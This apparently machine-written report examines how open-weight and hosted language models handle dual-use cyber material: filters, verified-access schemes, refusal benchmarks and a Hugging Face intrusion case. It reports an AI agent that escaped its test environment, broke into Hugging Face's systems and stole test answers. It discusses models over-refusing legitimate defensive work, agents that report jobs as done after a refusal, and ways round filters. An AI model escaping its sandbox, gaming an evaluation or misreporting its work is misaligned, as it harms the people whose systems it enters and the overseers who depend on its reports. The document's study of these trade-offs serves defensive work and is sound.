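# Open-weight language models and sensitive cyber artifacts: what is gained and lost without provider filters, monitoring and updates

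## Open weights, hosted models and sensitive cyber artifacts

An open-weight language model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people use language models in another form, as hosted models: a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, and users send it text and get text back. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer open-weight models, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and so do Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The strongest models for cyber work have so far been ones whose parameters stay private, at least on the tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute describes in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

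People who investigate break-ins, take malicious software apart or look for flaws in programs handle material every day that criminals could also use. Companies that host models screen requests for such material, and their filters often block investigators along with criminals. Investigators can continue their work by running a downloaded model themselves, but no company can filter, monitor, correct or withdraw that copy, whoever is running it.

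### What weights are, and what "open" leaves out

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. A program turns the text into numbers and combines them in a fixed order with billions of other numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the predictions. Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At one byte each, they fill about 750 gigabytes. The page also links to 37 compressed versions, which need less memory but lose some precision.

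*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model strictly. The developer must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the fragments the model works on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and see every probability it calculates. The paper defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that turns the user's text into a reply. That procedure may contain one or more language models, with other processing before and after. The user of a closed model therefore only has access to the model through the system built around it.

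People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition of open-source AI requires not only the weights but also the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some critics find even that too lax, including the security writer Schneier (2024), who objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that it lets developers keep training data secret, when for a neural network the data is the source code. Releasing only the weights falls short on either view, but this matters less for security work than for science, since anyone can use or alter a model with just the weights and the code to run them.

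Licences also give developers little control over how their models are used. The permissive licences common among these models grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute them, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that they leave little legal room for restrictions on use. Stricter terms have not worked much better. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this episode that legal protections offer little practical security once the weights are public.

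### Three ways to run a model

Whether a model's weights are public is a separate question from whose computer runs it. The three common arrangements differ in who can filter requests, log them, update the model and cut a user off.

| | Developer's own service | Open model on a third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests | Developer | Host, if it chooses to | User, if they choose to |
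| Log requests | Developer | Host | User |
| Update the model | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, for its own customers | User, by fetching a new version |
| Cut off use | Developer | Host, on its own service only | Nobody outside |

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, filter outputs, restrict access and replace the model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is typical, a safeguards team monitors for violations, real-time filters may block some outputs, and the company may warn users or throttle, suspend or end their access. Replacing the model fixes faults for every user at once but can also break tools built on the old version.

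A third-party host is a company that loads published weights onto its servers and sells access to them. To the customer this feels just like using a closed model, and the host can read what the customer sends, but the developer is no longer involved. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that those who deploy these open-weight models will in some contexts have to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, see identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and deployers as the main controls that remain. These controls are weak because a customer banned by one host can take the same weights to another or run them at home.

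Cloud companies also sell access to closed models, but using another company's servers weakens the developer's control only when the weights are public. Anthropic relaxes its cyber filters for approved security professionals only if people can review the automated safety flags. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support that review in October 2026, so Anthropic limited the relaxed access there to customers who already had an exemption from its data-retention rules.

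Self-hosting means running the downloaded model on hardware that the user controls. No text goes back to the developer, and the model stays the same until the user changes it. In an interview with CBS News, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that self-hosting replaces the fee per request with the costs of computers, engineers, maintenance and checking the model's output. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), hardware restricts self-hosting to small models, which are typically weaker than the best hosted ones. This limit applies to a person with a laptop, but much less to a company with a rack of servers or a well-funded criminal group.

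### The artifacts, and why defenders need them

A sensitive cyber artifact is security material useful to both attackers and defenders. Five kinds come up often.

Exploit code uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner does not allow. Defenders run it against their own machines to learn whether a flaw exposes them, and run it again after a repair to see whether the flaw is fixed. A malware sample is a copy of a malicious program. Analysts take it apart to find out what it steals, how it spreads and which traces would reveal it on other machines.

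Attack logs record each command an intruder ran, so a response team can use them to reconstruct the sequence of events and work out which passwords to replace. Command-and-control traces are the addresses and messages an intruder uses to control compromised machines. A defender who recognises them can block the traffic and search for further victims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that hosted models refused to process attack commands, exploit payloads and command-and-control material when the company investigated an intrusion that July. Logs are also sensitive because they may contain the victim's working credentials.

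Unpublished vulnerability details describe a flaw that has no public fix yet. The software's maintainers need them to write a fix, but anyone else who gets them first has a head start in attacking the program's users. AI models now find many such flaws. Z.ai's disclosure ledger documented 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

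Security people call material like this dual-use because the same item can serve attack or defence, and the item alone doesn't show which. One option is to judge by conduct, as GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, does. GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed separating actively harmful content from code stored to support research. Under its policy on active malware and exploits, GitHub accepts exploit and malware research but bars using the site to deliver malicious programs or run command-and-control servers.

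A model provider has a harder job because it mostly sees requests and has to guess at the conduct behind them. Anthropic therefore sorted requests by type of activity. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set out two blocked categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, had little or no defensive purpose. Anthropic also blocked high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, by default but could unblock them for defenders who applied.

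### Reading an artifact and making one

An analyst may ask a model to explain an existing artifact or to produce a new one, and the risks differ. When the model analyses malware, someone already has that malware, so the main risk is exposing the sample or log, along with any passwords in it, to whoever runs the model. Where the model runs therefore matters mainly for confidentiality. When the model writes a new exploit, it may give the exploit's owner an ability they lacked, so the main concern in choosing where to run the model is misuse.

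Providers already treat defensive work and exploit development differently. In the October 2026 tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, malware analysis and incident response fall under Defense Access, which individuals can apply for and which the company aims to decide on within two days. Exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which only organisations can apply for. It covers up to 75 users by default, and the target for a decision is two weeks.

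The line between analysing sensitive cyber artifacts and producing them is not clear-cut, though. Checking whether a suspected flaw is real often means writing code that triggers it, so a defender doing analysis ends up producing an artifact too. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in the lower tier and exploit development in the higher one, but a defender may do both in one afternoon. Analysis can also help with production, since someone who understands a piece of malware can reuse it more easily. The distinction helps in judging what could go wrong, but it works poorly as a rule for an automatic filter.

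### Safeguards outside the weights and inside them

System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include classifiers that screen requests, monitoring teams and account bans. All three require control over access to the model, as UK AISI points out, so a developer cannot apply them everywhere once the weights are public. Model-level safeguards are in the weights themselves. The main one is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which developers instil by training. Downloaded copies keep this training, although people who have the weights can often undo it.

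Some developers publish a filter alongside their weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these filters are system-level safeguards that anyone running the model can switch off. They are still useful to a company that wants to offer a well-behaved service.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much each layer does. Daybreak is the company's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI assembled a set of advanced requests, such as for exploit chains and login bypasses, and counted how often each version of its model completed them.

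| Version | System-level cyber filters | Training | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted access | Removed | Standard | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, higher vetted tier | Relaxed access for approved work | Further training to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because nearly all the blocking came from the weights, and only retraining changed that. This result shouldn't be generalised to all security work, since the test is OpenAI's own and consists of requests near the offensive end, most of them for producing something. OpenAI also acknowledged that its outer filters can block legitimate defensive work, so someone who only wants a log explained may well be blocked more by the filters than by the training.

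### Two cases that strain the definitions

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time GLM-5.3 was only a hosted model, which selected security partners used in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights. People who use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service are still subject to its filters, which according to eWeek reject malicious requests and reserve sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves avoids those filters. GLM-5.3 is therefore both open-weight, since anyone can obtain the weights, and hosted, when a request goes through Z.ai's service. Z.ai conceded, Axios noted, that it could not control how people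 use or modify the model after publication.

The opposite case is a vetted user of a closed model. Under verified access, a provider relaxes its cyber filters for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. These users may get help with exploits that ordinary customers would not, which is a little like having an open model, but the provider still hosts the model and controls access to it. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It normally requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, but organisations with an exemption can join without it. OpenAI has kept control of its retrained model even though most refusals are gone from the weights. It keeps those weights on its own servers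 and monitors approved users.

The central trade-off follows from that control. Once defenders have a copy of the weights on their own disk, a provider cannot interrupt an investigation by filtering requests, suspending an account or changing its policy, and no outside company needs to see the evidence. Criminals with a copy of the same weights get the same protection from cutoffs and the same privacy, and the developer cannot revoke either copy.

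## Why hosted filters block defenders as well as attackers

By August 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Following a single request through a provider's system helps explain why.

### The path of a request

The provider first checks the account. Membership in a verified-access scheme relaxes the later filters, and a bad record can tighten them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

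Requests then go through an input classifier, a separate AI model that sorts them into categories. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers on prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public-facing systems, and benign uses such as log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart. It means to block only the first two. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic adds a "safety margin" that blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. This catches more harmful requests but also stops some harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

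Even if a request passes the filters, the model may still refuse it because of its training, sometimes offering a milder alternative. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The model declined and offered to write a scanner for affected versions.

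Output classifiers then check what the model writes. On a long task that a model carries out alone, a filter can interrupt it midway. In *CyberDualEval*, a test of ten models on security tasks, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) recorded how far each model got before a block. With GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 blocks came immediately, while Opus 4.8 had used about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on average before a block. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left working attack code in its workspace when the block came. An attacker would have had the code by then, and a defender could still have lost the rest of the session.

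Finally, staff may review stored requests that automated systems have flagged. This happens too late to block those requests, but closing the account prevents further requests from it.

It is hard to say which of these layers blocks the most. Saebo and colleagues attributed 99.5% of the refusals they recorded from closed models to the providers' filters and 0.5% to the models themselves. CyberScoop reported a similar pattern for Opus 4.8, which could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known flaws without its safeguards and about 1% with them. OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to point the other way, since removing the outer filters barely raised the share of advanced requests that the model completed. The results are compatible because Saebo and colleagues ended each run at the first filter message, so they could not see whether the model would also have refused. The model may therefore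 still refuse a defender who gets past the filter.

### Same material, different people

Defenders and attackers submit the same material. For example, an exploit in a victim's logs can be identical to the one on the attacker's machine. If the text is the same and the filter uses nothing else, it can't distinguish the two senders, so it blocks both at the same rate. Making the filter stricter or looser then changes the blocking rate equally for both groups.

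Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests containing live attack material, 9,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers. Its filter blocks 90% of these requests. The provider then adds verified access, which lets approved users skip the filter.

| | Defender requests blocked (of 9,000) | Attacker requests blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8,100 | 900 |
| Verified access for 80% of defenders and, by mistake, 2% of attackers | 1,620 | 882 |
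| Verified access for 80% of defenders and, by mistake, 20% of attackers | 1,620 | 720 |

With the filter alone, the provider blocks nine defender requests for every attacker request, the same ratio as in the incoming traffic. Changing the filter's strictness doesn't alter that ratio, so most blocked requests come from defenders whenever they send most of the traffic. A provider could still reasonably keep the filter if it believed that one successful attacker request does more than nine times as much harm as one blocked defender request.

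Verified access changes the ratio because it adds information about the sender. In the second row, 7,200 defender requests skip the filter, which blocks 90% of the remaining 1,800. Only 20 attacker requests skip it, and the filter blocks 90% of the other 980. Defender blocks fall by four-fifths, while the number of attacker requests that get through rises from 100 to 118. These results depend heavily on good checks. If a fifth of attackers gain approval by deception or steal an approved account, as in the third row, 280 of their requests get through, nearly three times as many as with the filter alone. The example also favors verified access by assuming that approved users never face another block.

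### Rules based on the task

Attackers and defenders are more likely to submit the same material to a model than to ask it to do the same things with that material. Someone who has just carried out an attack needs a timeline of it less than the victim does. Anthropic uses this difference in its categories, which count reverse engineering of malware as benign and writing malware as prohibited.

Hosted filters often block incident responders, even though that list should allow most of their work. Anthropic warns users without verification that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and Hugging Face's investigators could not get hosted models to process their attack logs. A likely cause is that defenders work with the same material the filters are meant to block. Anthropic's prohibited list includes command-and-control channels and techniques for evading security software. The log of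 a real intrusion may contain many examples of both, so a classifier can easily mistake a request to explain the log for a request to help with an attack.

Anthropic set narrower filters for Claude Opus 5. Every user can search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the filters block the same search in compiled binaries, the form companies usually ship. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more often responsible for the software. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, although penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit generation stayed blocked.

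The rule separates defenders from attackers only roughly, because attackers can read the source code of open-source projects, while malware analysts and companies that buy commercial software often have only the binary. Anthropic could also be more lenient with Opus 5 because that model was much worse at exploiting flaws than Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from the same period.

Another of Anthropic's rules is harder to apply before a search is run. The company aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, while letting it find those they could. Two users may ask for the same search of the same program, and only the result shows whether the rule allows it.

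Tightening a filter can also hinder defenders considerably while adding little protection. Researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic had found that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It had produced a demonstration of one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

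### How well models separate safe requests from risky ones

In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the same kinds of offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark on it. These were all tasks that a cautious provider might want to refuse, so a model that refuses everything would get the same result as one that refuses only dangerous requests.

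CyberDualEval measures both kinds of error. Saebo and colleagues collected 430 tasks, each built on a known flaw in real software or a puzzle from a hacking contest, and turned each into three requests. The analysis request gives the model source code and asks it to find and explain a flaw. The proof-of-concept request gives it the code and a description of the flaw, and asks for a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. The exploit request asks it to reach an attacker's goal, such as running its own commands on a server. Each of the 1,290 requests starts afresh, so refusing one doesn't affect the next.

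All analysis requests counted as safe and all exploit requests as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some merely crash a program and others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that left an attacker less work to do. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe, which gave 157 safe proofs of concept and 273 risky ones. Pairs of experts gave the same score about half the time, but they agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky in 82% of cases.

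A side experiment supports the scoring. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, tried to write exploits with and without a ready-made proof of concept. Of the 27 flaws with a score of 4, it succeeded on 26 with the proof of concept and 15 without. Of the 24 flaws with a score of 3, it succeeded on 17 with the proof of concept and 14 without.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, because they refused every proof of concept, however harmless. GPT-6 Astra did best of the seven overall. It answered all but five of the 430 analysis requests and refused everything else. A filter that answered every analysis request and refused the rest, regardless of content, would have scored slightly higher.

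The other two closed models refused less often but were hardly better at distinguishing safe proofs of concept from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the safe ones (93%) than of the risky ones (76%).

The open-weight models hardly refused. Of 1,290 requests each, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and MiMo V2.6 Pro ten, and all ten of MiMo's refusals came from its hosting company's filter. On the requests whose answers could be checked automatically, these three models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. No closed model matched them on the safe requests, though some were very capable when they answered. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it accepted, but it accepted only 38%.

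A model with a perfect score on CyberDualEval would still block many defenders, because the benchmark counts every exploit request as one the model should refuse, even though defenders need exploits to test their own repairs. The benchmark also contains only software flaws, with no attack logs or malware samples, so it measures incident response only indirectly.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether it helps for users to say who they are. On 50 of the tasks, they added an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a hired penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. This changed little for three of the five models. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, between 37% and 51% depending on the sentence, down from 53%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, between 21% and 51%, down from 55%. Neither change helps a provider separate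 defenders from attackers, since an attacker can type the same sentence and context is useful to a filter only when it is hard to fake.

### Who gets verified access

Anthropic accepts that the material is not enough to separate legitimate from harmful cases of high-risk dual use, and writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Verified access is an attempt to check both outside the conversation. In the React example, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary account but wrote the exploit and a guide to it when a verified account made the same request. It still declined to run the exploit against a live website. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for doing so and tested it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

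The schemes grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI announced its scheme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. About 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for wide release. Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding tiers to its scheme so that more people could qualify. Anthropic later widened access too. In August it added the successor model to its Claude Security product, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced, and since October every tier of the Cyber Verification Program has included newer Mythos models.

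To join that programme, an individual now needs a paid plan and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even for Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. High demand has delayed these decisions beyond the two-week target. Specialized Access, the highest tier, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and limits each organisation to 25 users by default.

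OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and its Red tier adds models trained to refuse less. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepts individuals in both tiers, and since September it has required them to use hardware security keys. Even approved users may not get an answer. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier model for the most trusted users, completed only 57% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, far fewer than its successor, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. In November the company introduced an even stronger model, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, first to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak. It also relays a complaint from some researchers that the Blue tier's limits put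 them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Both schemes leave gaps. Anthropic's excludes anyone on a free plan, and an independent researcher who develops exploits cannot get the tier meant for that work. Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs separate permission, which takes about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* allows work on other people's systems with their explicit authorisation, but forbids passing the access on to customers. It also says that reviewers consider how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely, which may favour established names over a small company with an urgent problem.

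Defenders who qualify for verified access also need to get it in time. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, argued that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters. She overstated the case, since OpenAI had been offering verified defenders help with malware analysis for months. But Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme only after the break-in, and a company under attack has little time to fill in an application. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for an emergency, though quick for an identity check. Kelley advised keeping a vetted, self-hosted model ready as a backup, so that a provider's filter cannot lock a team out of its own investigation.

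## What running a model locally preserves: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, in the middle of an investigation, Hugging Face had to set up the kind of backup Kelley recommends. The company described the episode in a July 16 disclosure and, eleven days later, in a technical follow-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### The investigation

An AI agent acting without human direction broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Its recorded actions run from July 9 to July 13, the last coming after the security team had cut its network access. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward on July 21. According to the two companies' statements, set out in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals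 turned down, and the models left the test environment to steal the answers.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in, though late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had detected signs of the attack, but nothing had connected them or raised their priority in time. The agent was busiest on Saturday, when it took 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

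The responders then had to find out which passwords and keys to replace, whether the agent had taken customers' data, and which of its actions were decoys. The evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent material from it to hosted models, whose filters blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the follow-up identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they "refused a large part of that work", though not all of it.

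The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on its own servers. Analysis agents built on the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the agent had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

GLM-5.2 also decoded most of the material that the agent had scrambled, according to the summary reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them, and that decoding revealed the rest. A team that had stopped at the plain search could have left working credentials in place.

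The investigators concluded that the agent had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test it was trying to cheat on. The only customer records it had read were technical data about search queries. It had also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

Some coverage gave GLM-5.2 a bigger role than Hugging Face did, which describes using it for the analysis. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits it with helping to rein in the attack. The estimate of hours instead of days is Hugging Face's own, and nobody timed a second team working without the model. The full timeline took until July 27, and noze thinks an independent forensic team still needs to confirm it.

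### What came from the location and what came from the model

When Hugging Face switched, it changed both the model and the computer the model ran on. The three benefits it gained have different causes.

Hugging Face reported that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left its environment during the local analysis. This confidentiality depended only on where the model ran, so any model on the same servers would have kept the log private, even one that refused to read it. A log containing stolen credentials is most dangerous before the victim has replaced them, which is also when responders most need to analyse it. Whatever the responders put in their earlier, blocked requests had already left Hugging Face's environment, because a provider must receive a request before it can block it.

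Access to the artifacts depended both on self-hosting and on the model not refusing. Self-hosting removed the provider's classifiers and account checks, but it could not remove any refusals trained into the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that such refusals also occur in open-weight models. It measures how often three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help on 2,390 legitimate requests, which student teams had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. A defender running Llama locally would therefore still have received a refusal or a vague answer to about one in fifteen of these requests.

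Across the three models, the rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis, the task on which Hugging Face got stuck. Hugging Face's experience probably differed because it was submitting real attack commands in bulk, while the students' log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks.

Explaining the purpose did not help the students. Requests that mentioned authorisation, such as by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. They point out that a person can reword a question, but an automated agent may fail and report the job as done. Hugging Face was using agents on thousands of events, so even a modest refusal rate built into the weights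 could have left gaps in its timeline.

GLM-5.2 seldom refuses security work. In an assessment finished the day before the intrusion began, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model's safeguards allow help with developing exploits (CAISI, 2026). Explaining a log is a much milder request. Other open-weight models are mostly similar, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from UK AISI. GLM-5.2 on a rented service without filters would probably have answered Hugging Face too, but the service would have received the logs.

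Holding the weights made Hugging Face independent of a provider's rules. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders can't have their tools refusing malicious files or "getting your account flagged" during an incident. His team needed no provider account to run GLM-5.2, and the model's MIT licence let them use it without asking permission. Users of hosted models also risked losing access that summer. In June, the US government had used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5.

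### Whether verified access would have been enough

Both large providers already had programs for vetted defenders. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes triggering Anthropic's filter in April while asking about settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The error message included an invitation to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

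If Hugging Face had held such an approval before July 9, it could probably have done much of the analysis on a hosted model. This isn't certain, because approved users still meet blocks and Anthropic's current tiers began only in October. Applying during the incident would have been too slow. GLM-5.2 finished the first analysis in hours, while OpenAI announced Hugging Face's admission to its scheme only on July 21.

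Advance approval would have left the other two problems unsolved. The log would still have gone to an outside company, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. The provider could also have changed its terms or filters during the investigation.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and gave defenders the same advice Kelley did. Delangue went further on X, calling for more powerful models "without restrictions" for all defenders. His business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in that view, and he had opposed limits on them before. That interest matters more for the claims about speed and how widely the lesson applies than for the report of refusals, which agrees with Anthropic's own warnings about its classifiers and with independent tests.

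Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, drew a different lesson. He told CNA that American companies should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusal with controlled access for particular users. That would suit a bank that can register in advance and accepts data retention, but it would do little to help a company whose contracts forbid sending logs to outsiders.

### Hardware and cost

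GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights. It runs faster because it uses around 40 billion of them for each word fragment, but the machine still has to keep them all in memory. Compressed versions take up less memory. The first three rows below come from vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide to running the model with a widely used program. The last two come from the compression specialist Unsloth, as relayed by Codersera (2026).

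| Version of GLM-5.2 | Memory | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1,786 GB | Several linked servers |
| 8-bit | 893 GB | One server with eight data-centre GPUs |
| NVIDIA's partly 4-bit version | 558 GB | One server with GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation |
| Other 4-bit versions | 372–476 GB | Workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory |
| 2-bit | About 239 GB | Mac with 256 GB, or a PC with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory |

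Hugging Face used NVIDIA's compressed version, according to noze. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the 8-bit version on five benchmarks, covering subjects such as science questions and customer service, and the two versions scored within one percentage point of each other. None of the benchmarks tested security work.

Few small organisations own a server like that, but they can rent one. Spheron AI, a rental company, lists four NVIDIA B300 GPUs at about $46 an hour and eight B200s at about $89, or between $1,100 and $2,100 a day. Many small firms could pay that for a few days during a serious incident, but most could not pay the $33,000 to $64,000 a month it would cost to keep the machine on permanently. Renting also weakens the confidentiality benefit, because the log sits on another company's hardware, even though no AI provider is screening the requests.

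The cheaper versions run on a strong workstation, but slowly, and much of what Hugging Face gained was speed. Suppose a model has to write 500 tokens about each of 17,600 actions, or 8.8 million tokens in all. A server that handles many requests at once and writes 1,000 tokens a second would finish in under two and a half hours, while a workstation writing 10 a second would need about ten days. These speeds are illustrative, but a gap that large determines whether the analysis is ready while the team can still act on it.

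A much smaller model would be faster on modest hardware. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.6 would be enough, or whether small companies without an expensive server were left exposed. Another replied that four of NVIDIA's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2, but gave no measurements. The Hugging Face case cannot answer the first reader's question, because the team used one of the strongest open models available. A small model may well be able to summarise commands and pick out internet addresses. Breaking an unfamiliar encoding is harder, and a weak model that failed at it could leave the responders with only the quarter of the secrets that a plain search found.

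A company can test a candidate model by running the log of an old incident through it before a new one happens. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attacker material. A company that plans to rent should rehearse renting too, because NVIDIA's version is about 465 gigabytes and takes an hour to download on a fast connection even when nothing goes wrong.

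### What the operator has to do instead

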